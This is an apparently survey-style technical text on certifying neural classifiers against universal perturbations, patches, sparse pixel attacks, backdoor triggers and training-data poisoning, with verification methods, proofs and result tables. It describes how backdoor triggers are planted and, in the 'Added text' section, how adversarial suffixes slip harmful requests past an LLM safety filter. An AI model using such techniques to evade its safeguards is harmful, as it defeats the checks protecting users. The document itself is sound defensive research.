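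Splitting the ball into smaller parts and computing new bounds for each would recover some of this loss. The guaranteed accuracy for the whole ball is then the lowest guaranteed for any part. But even halving the range of each pixel once gives 2^784 parts for an MNIST image. Splitting every pixel is therefore infeasible, and a verifier would have to split a few well-chosen neurons instead.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

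Zeng and colleagues compared their program with sample-wise certification using the same bound-propagation library. They averaged results over three random seeds and 100 random test images. The table shows certified accuracy on MNIST, with the sample-wise figure before the universal one. Adversarial training used perturbations of up to 32/255.

| Training | ε | Conv-small | Conv-4-layer | Conv-big |
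|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4/255 | 94.00% / 95.00% | 93.33% / 95.33% | 41.67% / 45.33% |
| Ordinary | 6/255 | 80.67% / 86.33% | 69.00% / 78.67% | 6.67% / 8.67% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 52.33% / 63.33% | 40.67% / 52.00% | 0% / 0% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 94.67% / 95.33% | 96.67% / 97.00% | 69.67% / 70.67% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 34.67% / 44.33% | 54.33% / 67.00% | 0% / 0% |

Sharing the perturbation helps most in the middle of the range. The largest gain is 12.67 points, for the adversarially trained Conv-4-layer at 32/255. The gain can only be small when the sample-wise method already certifies nearly every image, and it is zero when that method certifies none, because the universal method then certifies none either.

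CIFAR-10 networks adversarially trained at 8/255 follow the same pattern. On ResNet-2B, sharing raised certified accuracy from 43.33% to 46.33% at 1/255 and from 28.67% to 33.00% at 3/255. The larger ResNet-4B had higher certified accuracy at 1/255, 51.00% without sharing and 54.67% with it, but at 3/255 both methods gave 0%.

Negative values of b would explain why both methods reach zero at the same radius. The deeper networks reach zero first, as expected if errors in the bounds accumulate from layer to layer. Conv-big has seven layers, while the other two MNIST networks have four each. Zeng and colleagues also suspect that the larger network has looser bounds, but they don't report b, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. The geometric limits can't be the cause on MNIST, because 8/255 and 32/255 are both well below them.

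### From a sample to all images

A universal certificate for 100 images doesn't automatically apply to other images. Sample-wise certificates have a similar problem, but here the perturbation itself depends on the sample, because the worst δ for these 100 images need not be the worst for the population. Zeng and colleagues prove a correction with the following argument:

1. Let δ* be the perturbation in the ball that lowers accuracy most over the whole population. It does not depend on which images are in the sample.
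2. At δ*, each sampled image either keeps its certificate or loses it. The certified share in the sample is therefore an average of n independent yes-or-no results, and Bennett's inequality limits how far it is likely to exceed the population's share.
3. The program minimises over all δ, so its result is no higher than the certified share in the sample at δ*.
4. Subtracting the correction t from the program's result therefore gives a lower bound on the population's accuracy at δ*, and so on its accuracy under every allowed perturbation.

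For a permitted failure probability ξ, the correction is the solution of

$$(1+4t)\ln(1+4t)-4t=\frac{4}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\xi}$$

At 90% confidence, it is about 11.5 percentage points for 100 images and 3.5 for 1,000. With 1,000 images, Zeng and colleagues guarantee that the ordinarily trained Conv-4-layer model has an accuracy above 84.73% at a perturbation size of 6/255.

Adding back the correction implies that the program certified about 88% of the 1,000 images, compared with an average of 78.67% in the samples of 100. Larger samples tend to give higher figures because a perturbation that causes many errors on 100 particular images rarely causes errors at the same rate on 1,000. The worst-case accuracy on a large set is never lower than the average of the worst-case accuracies on its equal-sized parts, because each part can have its own δ. If each part is a single image, this average is the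 sample-wise value.

If the program certifies no images in the sample, the corrected guarantee for the population is also zero, however large the sample is.

### A radius of 80/255

Zeng and colleagues also compared six training methods at 16/255 and at 80/255, which is about a third of the pixel range. Two of the methods are forms of universal adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbations that are each designed to cause errors on many images. FGSM is an attack that takes a single gradient step. The table gives the lowest average accuracy under the three universal attacks they tried.

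| Training | Certified at 16/255 | Clean accuracy, networks for 80/255 | Lowest accuracy under attack at 80/255 | Certified at 80/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.33% | 99.03% | 26.46% | 0% |
| Adversarial, FGSM | 27.33% | 98.94% | 79.22% | 0% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 30.67% | 98.75% | 95.13% | 0% |
| Universal adversarial, FGSM | 24.00% | 99.20% | 96.68% | 0% |
| Universal adversarial, PGD | 28.99% | 99.02% | 97.50% | 0% |
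| Interval bounds | 95.66% | 96.04% | 94.83% | 40.67% |

At 80/255, five of the six networks have a certified accuracy of zero, although the attacks barely affect some of them. The true worst-case accuracy of the network with PGD-based universal training could be anywhere from 0% to 97.50%. The attacks may have missed a much better perturbation, but one would also expect a gap this wide if the bounds were too loose. The sixth network, which is interval-trained, has a certified accuracy 54 points below its accuracy under attack.

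The captions for these results give the network as ResNet-4B and the dataset as CIFAR-10, which is probably wrong. In the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment, an adversarially trained ResNet-4B had no certificates at 3/255, but here PGD training gives 30.67% at a radius more than five times as large. The 99% clean accuracy is also far higher than that of other robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) reports 48.94% clean accuracy and 39.05% universal certified accuracy for an interval-trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. For an interval-trained MNIST network at a radius of 0.1, it reports 98.84% and 98.12%, which are much closer to the figures in the table. *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) also found that interval training gave 78% certified accuracy on MNIST and almost none on CIFAR-10.

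Zeng and colleagues also write that universal adversarial training achieves higher certified accuracy than ordinary adversarial training at the larger radius, but they report zero for both. The comparison therefore shouldn't count as evidence about CIFAR-10.

If the images are MNIST digits, geometry doesn't force any of the zeros, because the radius of 80/255 (about 0.314) is below the geometric limit of 94/255 for the training digits. Other networks have sample-wise certificates for about 94% of MNIST test images at a radius of 0.3, just below 80/255.

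### Linking the runs inside the network

Zeng and colleagues compute the linear bounds for each image separately and connect the images only through the shared δ. A verifier can also use the connection inside the network, as RaVeN (Banerjee, Xu and Singh, 2024) does by tracking how much the value of the same neuron differs between two runs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps. RaVeN starts with the difference between the two inputs and multiplies it by the weights at each linear layer. At each ReLU, it bounds the new difference from above and below with two straight lines. If the ReLU's input is negative in both runs, the difference after it is exactly zero.

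With a universal perturbation δ, the difference between x + δ and z + δ is always x − z. A ReLU can shrink a difference or leave it unchanged, but can't reverse its sign. The bounds on the differences therefore don't have to widen without limit as ε grows, unlike the bounds on the values themselves. In the two-input example, the first perturbed number is always larger than the second by 2. They can't both be misclassified, because that would require the first to be zero or negative and the second to be zero or positive. The difference alone therefore proves the 50% for an unlimited δ.

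RACoon, the verifier in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, links the runs by choosing the slopes of the lower ReLU lines jointly for a whole group of images. For a group with one wrong class per image, RACoon assigns each image a weight w_i, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1, and maximises

$$\sum_i w_i b_i-\varepsilon\,\Big\|\sum_i w_i a_i\Big\|_1$$

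over the weights and the slopes. This is a lower bound on the weighted average of the margins. If it is positive, at least one margin in the group is positive under every shared δ, so no perturbation breaks all the images together. Opposite coefficients cancel inside the norm. In the two-input example, a is 1 for one input and −1 for the other, and equal weights give a bound of 1 at every ε.

A set of k images has 2^k − 1 groups, too many to check them all. RACoon first removes the images that already have a sample-wise certificate. From the rest, it selects the images closest to having one, at most about ten, and optimises the slopes for small groups of them. It then puts all the resulting bounds into a MILP like that of Zeng and colleagues. The certificate is valid even if the optimisation doesn't find the best slopes.

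The table gives universal certified accuracies from the three methods, averaged over ten random sets of 20 MNIST images or 10 CIFAR-10 images. COLT and DiffAI are certified training methods.

| Dataset and training | ε | Sample-wise | Zeng and colleagues' method | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.08 | 38.5% | 48.0% | 54.0% |
| MNIST, COLT | 0.15 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| MNIST, intervals (medium network) | 0.20 | 80.5% | 82.0% | 93.5% |
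| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 1/255 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, intervals (medium network) | 3/255 | 46.0% | 50.0% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10, intervals (small network) | 6/255 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, DiffAI | 8/255 | 16.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% |

So Zeng and colleagues' method failed to certify some cases because it treated the runs separately. Across all experiments, RACoon gained 3 to 6 points over their method on networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and 5 to 22 points on networks with certified training. It took less than 12 seconds per set.

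RACoon raises certified accuracy at moderate radii, but it still depends on b. A weighted average of negative numbers is negative, so if b is below zero for every image and every choice of slopes, no weights can make the bound positive. In the example with 100 duplicated pairs, changing the slopes can't raise b above 1 − 50ε, which is negative at ε = 8/255, so joint optimisation also fails at that radius.

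### Training against shared perturbations

The remaining option is to train networks whose bounds stay tight under shared perturbations. Xu and Singh's CITRUS was the first certified training method designed for this. It uses the fact that a universal perturbation is dangerous only if it works on several images. Training the network to resist perturbations that affect only one image lowers accuracy and adds little protection against universal attacks.

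For each small batch of training images, CITRUS finds an adversarial perturbation for every image. It then adds each perturbation to all the other images in the batch and computes interval bounds on a small box around each result. It calculates the training loss from these bounds. A batch of five images gives 20 boxes, and the computation grows with the square of the batch size.

Xu and Singh compared CITRUS with SABR and TAPS, two sample-wise certified training methods. They measured universal certified accuracy with RACoon on sets of five images and averaged the results over the whole test set.

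| Dataset and ε | Interval training | SABR | TAPS | CITRUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3: clean | 97.67% | 98.75% | 98.53% | 99.04% |
| MNIST, 0.3: certified | 94.76% | 95.37% | 95.24% | 95.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean | 66.84% | 79.24% | 79.76% | 83.45% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255: certified | 59.41% | 65.38% | 66.62% | 66.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean | 48.94% | 52.38% | 52.82% | 63.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: certified | 39.05% | 41.57% | 40.90% | 39.88% |

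CITRUS mainly improves clean accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is more than ten points higher than that of the other methods, but its universal certified accuracy is 39.88%, compared with 41.57% for SABR. When Xu and Singh also trained each image on its own perturbation, clean accuracy fell to 50.24% and certified accuracy barely changed, at 40.06%. Most of the lost clean accuracy therefore seems to come from training against attacks on individual images.

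Sets of five images limit how much a verifier can gain from sharing, so these figures probably understate what the networks could guarantee on the full test set. They are valid lower bounds for it, since one perturbation for all images can't do more damage than a separate perturbation for each set of five. Even so, the gain from sharing looks modest at this radius. The best sample-wise certified accuracy of a ReLU network at 8/255 in Melis and colleagues' 2026 comparison is 35.84%, about six points below SABR's universal figure. (The networks and verifiers differ, so this comparison is rough.)

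Universal adversarial training gives much higher clean accuracy but almost no certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Xu and Singh report 94.28% clean accuracy and 0.87% certified accuracy for the original method. A version that designs perturbations class by class reaches 94.91% clean accuracy and 1.51% certified accuracy. These networks may still resist many universal attacks.

### Universal certification in 2025 and 2026

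Published work from 2025 and 2026 doesn't appear to include a useful universal certificate at a large ℓ∞ radius. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) concerns training defences. Fukuda and colleagues still describe relational verification as much less explored than sample-wise verification. They cite RABBit, which applies branch and bound to universal perturbations by splitting individual neurons. Splitting neurons addresses the problem with b directly, but the number of cases can grow exponentially, as it does for sample-wise verifiers.

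Fukuda and colleagues' own verifier, SABRE, instead splits into cases by whether the difference between two runs at a chosen neuron is positive or negative, which gives tighter bounds on how the outputs differ. They tested it on 817 problems about global robustness, which requires that any two nearby inputs in a region give similar outputs. Splitting on differences could also suit universal perturbations, where the input difference stays fixed as ε grows, but they didn't test this.

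## Patches and backdoor triggers: restricting area or count instead of magnitude

A white square three pixels wide changes at most nine of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image. On a black background, the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 255/255, and at that radius only trivial certificates exist. A certificate can instead limit the number of pixels changed, or the area they cover, and let those pixels take any value. Its perturbation set includes the image with the square but excludes most other images.

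### Attacks that leave most pixels alone

Brown and colleagues (2017) created an adversarial patch that an attacker can print as a sticker. In their demonstration, a classifier correctly labelled a banana, but switched to "toaster" when the sticker was placed next to it. They optimised the pattern over many images, positions and angles, so it also works in scenes the attacker has never seen.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2019) put the weakness into the network during training. The attacker stamps a small pattern, such as a white square in one corner, on some of the training images and labels those images as one target class. The trained network classifies clean images normally but usually outputs the target class when the stamp is present.

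In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues instead blended a faint pattern into the whole image. This blended trigger can have a small ℓ∞ norm, but it changes nearly every pixel.

### How a backdoor affects certified accuracy

Zeng and colleagues tested both kinds of trigger on Conv-small, one of their MNIST networks, adding the trigger to 20% of the training images. They computed the universal certified accuracy at increasing radii and compared it with the accuracy of the same network trained on clean data.

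With a blended trigger of norm 5/255, the poisoned network's certified accuracy fell steeply before the radius reached 5/255. Any sound method must produce such a fall. If the trigger always works, the network assigns every image with the trigger to the target class, which is correct for only about 10% of them. A universal certificate at 5/255 covers the trigger, so certified accuracy at that radius can't exceed this figure. The clean Conv-small, by contrast, was still certified on most images at 6/255.

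With the BadNets trigger, soundness doesn't require the poisoned network's certified accuracy to fall until the ℓ∞ radius reaches 255/255. The clean network's certified accuracy reaches zero at a much smaller radius, so the clean and poisoned networks looked the same, whether the poisoned one was trained from scratch or from a clean network.

Even with the faint trigger, an early fall doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because loose bounds have the same effect. The comparison needs a clean network of the same type, which someone with a suspicious dataset may not have.

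For large triggers, Zeng and colleagues propose a workaround that requires only the suspicious training data:

1. Train ten networks on the data with different random seeds, using adversarial training at 16/255.
2. Run the certification on 100 images of random noise and compute the result separately for each class.
3. Average the results over the ten networks and look for a class that stands out.

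On CIFAR-10 with BadNets triggers, only the target class had a high certified figure, which rose with the share of poisoned images. Two other types of trigger gave similar results. Zeng and colleagues argue that this happens because adversarial training makes a network rely on features that small perturbations can't remove, and a bright stamp is one of the easiest of these to learn.

This detection method has no guarantee. Each certificate proves something about small changes to a noise image, but nothing proves that a backdoor must raise the figure for its target class, or that a high figure must come from a backdoor. All three experiments used class 0 as the target, so they don't show whether other target classes would stand out equally well. An attacker could also use a trigger that sends each class to a different wrong class, which might leave no single target class to find.

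### Patches of known size

A direct certificate against patches needs a different perturbation set. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) allows the attacker one square patch of at most a given size, anywhere in the image and with any content. The defence covers parts of the image using a fixed list of blank masks, chosen so that at least one completely hides the patch wherever it is.

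For an image 224 pixels wide and a patch 32 pixels wide, about 2% of the area, six mask positions in each direction are enough if each mask is 64 pixels wide. That makes 36 masks. The classifier then works as follows:

1. Cover the image with each mask in turn and classify the 36 results. If they all agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority. Keep it in place, add every mask on the list in turn, and classify again.
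3. If all these two-mask answers agree with the minority answer, return the minority answer.
4. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

An image is certified if the network classifies the clean version correctly under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. For 36 masks this takes 666 classifications. Under the mask M that hides the patch, the attacked image is identical to the clean image, which the network classifies correctly. If all the predictions in step 1 agree, they must therefore be correct.

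If they disagree, every pair of masks that includes M still gives the correct class. A wrong minority answer fails step 2 because M is one of the added masks, so it can't replace a correct majority. If the majority is wrong, the answer obtained with M is in the minority and passes step 2. The defence therefore returns the correct class for every patch of the permitted size.

The proof requires only a network that can recognise an image with two parts missing, and it does not bound any neuron or pixel value. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of test images against a patch covering 2% of the area, with a clean accuracy of 83.9%. Changing a patch of 32 × 32 colour pixels can produce a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of up to about 55, roughly a hundred times the radius at which Cohen and colleagues' smoothing certified about half of the ImageNet images.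 The patch certificate can cover such large changes because they are confined to one small area.

### A limited number of pixels

An attacker who can change any k pixels has many more options than one limited to a single patch. A 3 × 3 square has 676 possible positions in an MNIST image, but there are about 3 × 10^20 ways to choose nine pixels. A limit on the number of changed pixels is called an ℓ0 limit, after the ℓ0 "norm", which counts the changed pixels and ignores how much each one changes.

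Linear relaxation works for this set with one change to the last step. As before, let b be the value of the linear lower bound on the clean image. For each pixel v, let c_v be the largest amount by which changing that pixel within its range can lower the bound. Since the attacker can change only k pixels, the margin satisfies

$$m(x')\ \ge\ b-\big(\text{the sum of the } k \text{ largest values of } c_v\big)$$

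The ℓ∞ version subtracts a term for every pixel, but this one subtracts only k terms, so pixels can range from black to white without immediately making the certificate trivial.

The four-pixel classifier's first image has a margin of 1.4. Turning a bright pixel black or a dark pixel white lowers the margin by 0.9 for each pixel in the top row and by 0.8 for each in the bottom row. The worst single change leaves a margin of 0.5, so the image is certified against any change to one pixel. Changing both top-row pixels can lower the margin to −0.4.

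For real networks, this bound alone becomes too loose after a few pixels. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the problem by where the changed pixels are. Each case specifies a set of pixels, called the focus set, and limits how many changes may fall outside it. Suppose an image has eight pixels, the attacker may change four, and a case requires at least two of the changes to be in the focus set of pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8. If the four pixels with the largest c_v are all outside the focus set, the attacker can't change all of them, so the bound is tighter.

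If the verifier still can't prove a case, it can split the case by fixing the position of one more changed pixel or by replacing the focus set with several smaller ones that together cover all the possibilities. In the example, the sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain every pair of pixels from the original focus set, so proving these three cases proves the original. If all k positions are fixed and the bound still fails, an exact solver decides the case. The verifier first tests a sample of cases to estimate which way of splitting will be fastest.

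The table shows results for three of the networks Deng and colleagues tested, with 100 test images per network and a limit of 30 minutes per image. The number before the slash is how many images have a certificate, and the number after it is how many a strong attack failed to break.

| Network | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected (bfc1) | 91 / 91 | 81 / 82 | 47 / 68 | 13 / 59 |
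| MNIST, convolutional (bcv2) | 84 / 84 | 74 / 74 | 67 / 67 | 55 / 62 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional (bcv7) | 68 / 68 | 54 / 60 | 32 / 54 | 4 / 47 |

At three pixels these certificates are exact, because every image without one either has a known adversarial example or was misclassified before any pixels changed. At six pixels, most of the images without certificates for bfc1 and bcv7 are undecided. Across the eleven networks tested at five pixels, the method certified 641 of the 740 images that the attack had not broken, while the best earlier verifier certified 375. On CIFAR-10, which is harder because each pixel has three colour values, the method certified four of ten images at three pixels.

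*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) describes a smoothing method that can certify more pixels. The network classifies an image many times, each time seeing only a random selection of its pixels, and the majority vote decides the class. The attack can affect a vote only if the selection includes a changed pixel. If each vote uses 45 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, eight changed pixels can affect about 38% of the votes. A class with more than 88% of the votes therefore keeps its majority whatever values those eight pixels take. Twelve changed pixels can affect more than half the votes, so this selection size cannot provide a certificate for twelve pixels.

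### One stamp for all images

A BadNets attacker uses the same trigger on every image, which makes the attack easier to rule out. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, check whether a trained network has any trigger of a given size for a given target class. The trigger replaces the same block of pixels in every image and can give them any values.

For a 3 × 3 trigger, their method considers each position separately and lets the nine pixels vary between 0 and 1. Linear relaxation then gives a condition that the trigger must satisfy to make the network classify a particular image as the target class. A trigger that works on the whole set must satisfy the conditions for all the images at once, so if that is impossible at every position, no such trigger exists. Often one image is enough to rule out a position, because its score for the target class can't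 exceed its score for some other class.

Pham and Sun tested 51 MNIST networks with all ten target classes, using up to 100 images per test. In 455 of the 510 cases, they proved that no 3 × 3 trigger works on every image. This is a useful result for a perturbation that is shared by all inputs and has no limit on pixel values. But the guarantee is weak, since a trigger could still work on 99 of 100 images.

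A statistical test can extend proofs about small sets of images to a claim about all images. If some trigger works on at least 90% of all images, it works on all five images in a random set with a probability of at least 0.9^5, or about 59%. A sound proof that no trigger works on all five can then succeed for at most 41% of random sets. If the proof succeeds clearly more often than that, the user can conclude that no such trigger exists, with a small error probability that the user chooses. In one example, 95 random sets were enough to rule out triggers for the digit 0.

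With these settings, Pham and Sun ruled out triggers for every target class on three of six small networks, and for nine of the ten classes on a fourth. Checking one of the three, which has five hidden layers of 50 neurons each, took nearly six hours. In tests with a required success rate of 80%, they found working triggers for two target classes on a network that nobody had poisoned. But their method doesn't bound accuracy, because a stamp could also cause errors by sending different images to different wrong classes.

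### A limited number of poisoned training examples

A defender can also leave the trigger unrestricted and limit how many training examples the attacker controls. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) takes this approach. It splits the training data into separate parts using a fixed rule that depends only on each example's content. It then trains one network on each part, and the networks vote on every test image.

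One added or removed example affects only one part, so it can change only one vote. Suppose there are 50 networks, of which 31 vote "dog", 12 vote "cat" and 7 vote for other classes. In the worst case, each poisoned example moves one vote from "dog" to "cat" and reduces the lead of 19 by two. After nine such examples "dog" still wins by 22 to 21, and after ten it loses. The prediction therefore has a certificate against nine poisoned examples, whatever they look like and whatever labels they have. (Altering an existing example can count as two changes, one removal and one addition.)

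Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted examples on MNIST (about 0.8% of the training set) and against nine on CIFAR-10 (about 0.02%). In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, the attacker poisoned 20% of the training set, which is 12,000 images on MNIST. Splitting the training set into more parts allows more votes, but each network learns from fewer examples. With 50 parts, a CIFAR-10 network has only 1,000 training images.

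The certificate also covers test images that carry a trigger, but it guarantees only that the answer is the same as it would be without the poisoned examples. If the trigger is a large patch that hides the object, the answer may be wrong either way.

Another approach computes bounds on the weights of every network that could result from the permitted changes to the training data. Earlier versions used intervals, and errors accumulated until training diverged, much as they accumulate from layer to layer in ordinary verification. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) instead describes each training step exactly as an optimisation problem and simplifies only the range of weights passed on to the next step. In the paper's small example, intervals put the network's output between −4 and 2, while the exact method puts it between −4 and 0. The constraints can combine limits on the size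 and number of changes, or require that a feature never decreases. The method requires solving two optimisation problems for every weight at every training step.

### When the guarantee limits the size of the trigger

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, apply randomized smoothing to the training data. They make many copies of the training set with different Gaussian noise, train a network on each, and let the networks vote. If the attacker adds one pattern δ to r training images, the answer can't change as long as

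$$\|\delta\|_2 \;<\; \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt r}\,\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where σ is the noise level, p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the winning class, and p_B is an upper bound on that of the runner-up. The guarantee compares the network with one trained on the same images and labels but without the pattern. It doesn't cover the damage from the false labels themselves.

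Unlike the vote count of Levine and Feizi, this limit depends on how strong the pattern is. On MNIST, Weber and colleagues used σ = 0.5, 1,000 networks and an error probability of 0.001. With these settings, even if every network agrees, the certified norm is at most about 1.23/√r, where r is the number of poisoned training images. A pattern of norm 0.1, as in their experiments, can be certified for up to about 150 poisoned images. A white 3 × 3 square on a black background has a norm of 3, so it can't be certified even if it appears in only one training image.

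Weber and colleagues measured certified accuracy only on test images where the backdoor worked against an ordinary network. Certified accuracy was 23% to 25% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 9% to 16% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. One of their triggers is a single pixel, but a norm of 0.1 means a grey pixel changes by only a tenth of its range. The experiments therefore don't show protection against BadNets triggers at full strength. They list triggers without a norm limit as future work.

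### Added text

The same approach works for text, where the size of a change has no obvious meaning. Attackers can add a string of apparently random characters to a harmful request so that a language model's safety filter misses it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) limits the length of this suffix but not its content. Its method, erase-and-check, removes tokens (words or parts of words) one at a time from the end of the prompt, up to the limit. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags the full version or any shortened one. One shortened version is the original request, so any request the filter catches without a suffix is also caught with a suffix within the limit. With the model Llama 2 as the filter, this certified more than 90% of harmful prompts against suffixes of up to 20 tokens. The guarantee is one-sided, like that of the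 malware detector that counts suspicious functions, so it would hold even without a length limit. But then the system would check every possible beginning of a prompt, and might reject a harmless one like "How do I kill the weeds in my garden?" because the filter flags "How do I kill".

### Half of one image and half of another

For images, removing the limit on area or count causes the same failure as a large ℓ∞ radius. With a pixel-count limit, two images conflict at an image that takes half its pixels from each, rather than at their midpoint.

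An image made from the left half of a dog picture x and the right half of a cat picture z, each with d pixels, differs from each picture in at most d/2 pixels. If an attacker may change d/2 pixels, they can reach this mixed image from both x and z, just like the midpoint, so at most one of x and z can have a certificate.

The same is true of every pair of images from different classes, so all certified images must belong to one class. Certified accuracy then can't exceed the share of the largest class. The limit is 392 pixels for MNIST and 512 for CIFAR-10. In the four-pixel example it is two, which is also where the linear classifier loses its certificates. Randomized ablation has the same limit because, even if each vote uses only one pixel, changing half the pixels affects half the votes.

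Some images conflict at a smaller pixel count, because only the pixels where they differ matter. A typical MNIST digit has ink on about 150 pixels, so two digits differ in at most about 300, and changing half of those in each image can make the two identical. The resulting limit of about 150 pixels is still 25 times the largest number that Deng and colleagues tested. As with ℓ∞ certificates on CIFAR-10, current methods fail well below the geometric limit.

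Patch certificates fail in the same way if the patch may cover either half of the image. The attacker can turn x into the mixed image by covering its right half, and z by covering its left half. But if the patch must be square, two photographs that differ at every corner don't conflict until the patch covers the whole image, because two smaller squares can't cover all four corners between them.

A stamp shared by all images is weaker here too. If it covers the right half of every image, the left halves still differ, and a classifier can use them. But a stamp that covers the whole image makes all the images identical. Pham and Sun exclude this case as "hardly interesting in practice".

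Limits on how much training data an attacker can change have a similar threshold. Suppose two training sets contain the same pictures, but one has correct labels and the other has the labels "cat" and "dog" exchanged. A learning method that follows its data should give opposite answers after training on the two sets. Changing half of the examples in either set can produce the same mixed set. The method gives only one answer after training on the mixed set, so its answers for the two original sets can't both be certified against changes to half the data.

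### Choosing the limit in advance

One objection is that these certificates only help a defender who guesses the attack correctly. PatchCleanser's masks fit a patch of a particular size, and no mask may fully cover a slightly larger one. Its proof also assumes a single patch. A certificate for up to six changed pixels covers a few white dots but not a blended trigger of 5/255. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 covers the blended trigger but not one white dot on black. Even together, the two certificates don't cover an attack that combines the dots with the blended trigger.

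Some triggers don't fit any limit on pixel changes. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes triggers that flip, squeeze or recolour the image, as well as physical objects placed in the scene. Like rotations, shifts and changes in lighting, these can alter almost every pixel by a large amount. The paper also describes triggers that are already part of ordinary inputs, such as an unusual car colour or a particular name in a film review. These involve no perturbation, so a certificate about changes to the input doesn't cover them.

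A limit on the number of poisoned training examples can cover such triggers, because it applies whatever the trigger looks like. But using this limit means assuming that nobody has tampered with the training code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov modify that code to create poisoned inputs while the network trains, so the stored dataset contains no poisoned examples to count.

The objection is therefore right that a single certificate covers little, but it applies equally to ℓ∞ certificates, since 8/255 is also a guess about what attackers will do. Removing the limit would avoid the guess but make the certificate trivial. A guess is easier to defend when something outside the classifier restricts the attacker. For example, a company may know how many of its training images came from anonymous contributors, and a large sticker on a road sign is more likely to be noticed and removed. A six-pixel limit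 has no similar justification when the attacker can edit the image file.

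## Whether labels stay the same inside a large ball

A horizontal line at the top of a handwritten "1" can turn it into a "7". Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use this example to point out that some small changes to an image should change a classifier's output. If a certificate for the "1" covers a perturbation set that includes the line, it proves that the classifier will still output "1" when the line is added.

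Every certificate described so far assumes that the correct label is the same throughout the perturbation set. A verifier can't check this because it is given only the original image's label. The assumption is often false for large ℓ∞ balls, even at radii where certificates are still geometrically possible.

### Digits that change inside a certified ball

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested the assumption on MNIST. They looked for invariance-based adversarial examples: altered images that people assign to a new class while the classifier keeps its old answer. (In an ordinary adversarial example, the classifier changes its answer and people don't.) Their automated method has three steps:

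1. Pick a target digit that resembles the original, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize the training images of that digit by moderate amounts, and find the version closest to the original image.
3. Move every pixel of the original towards its value in that version, by at most ε.

The method doesn't use a classifier, so the same images can test any network. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The table gives the share of altered images that at least 70% of the people labelled as the same new digit.

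| Limit | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Unaltered digits caused almost no disagreement. On 98 of 100, every person gave the same label.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network trained with CROWN-IBP, which had a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images for that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's on only 63%. On the images altered by hand, its labels matched people's on 12%, as expected if it kept the original label on all of them. The proof behind the 87% is correct, but it only shows that the network keeps the original label, which is now wrong for many of these images.

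The human labels also imply a limit on certified accuracy. If the ball around an image contains a picture that people clearly read as a different digit, a classifier that agrees with people must change its answer within the ball, so it can't have a certificate for that image. At ε = 0.3, such a classifier could have certificates on at most about 74% of test digits. The best network in Melis and colleagues' comparison has them on 94%, so roughly one test digit in five probably has a certificate that covers a clear picture of another digit. At ε = 0.4, the limit is about 12%, hardly more than the 11.35% that a constant classifier achieves. A nearly trivial result is therefore correct at that radius, and a certified accuracy of 87% is a sign that the network gives the same answer even when the digit has changed.

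These limits are rough because they come from only 50 images. The researchers may also have missed some alterations that would have changed people's answers, in which case the true limits are even lower.

A limit on the number of changed pixels can also be loose enough for the true label to change. An automated attack that altered 26 pixels on average changed people's answers on 55 of 100 digits. No image is within reach of two typical images of different digits until the attacker can change about 150 pixels in each. The six-pixel certificates of Deng and colleagues are well below both numbers.

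### How training makes networks ignore real changes

Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that networks trained to resist norm-limited changes were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended networks. Tramèr and colleagues later found the same. An undefended network gave the new label to 51% of the images at ε = 0.4 that people relabelled. Binary-ABS, a defence that keeps 60% accuracy under ordinary attacks at that radius, gave the new label to 8% of them.

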